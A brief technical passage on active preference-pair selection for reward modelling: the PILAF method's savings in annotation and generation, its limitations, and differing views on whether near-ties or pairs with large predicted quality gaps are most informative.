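When answers were collected in rounds, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less annotation and training. Each pair takes 1.5 times as much generation as in ordinary sampling, but PILAF needs only about 60% as many pairs, so it uses about 0.9 times as much generation in total. On these figures, PILAF would be worthwhile even if answers were free. But the calculation behind PILAF holds only when the model's errors are small, and the method does not check which pairs earlier answers have already settled.

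Researchers still disagree about which pairs are most useful. Zhao and Jun favour near-ties, whereas *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) proposes two methods that favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. It also compares ways of choosing pairs by testing both the reward models and the language models trained on the resulting data.
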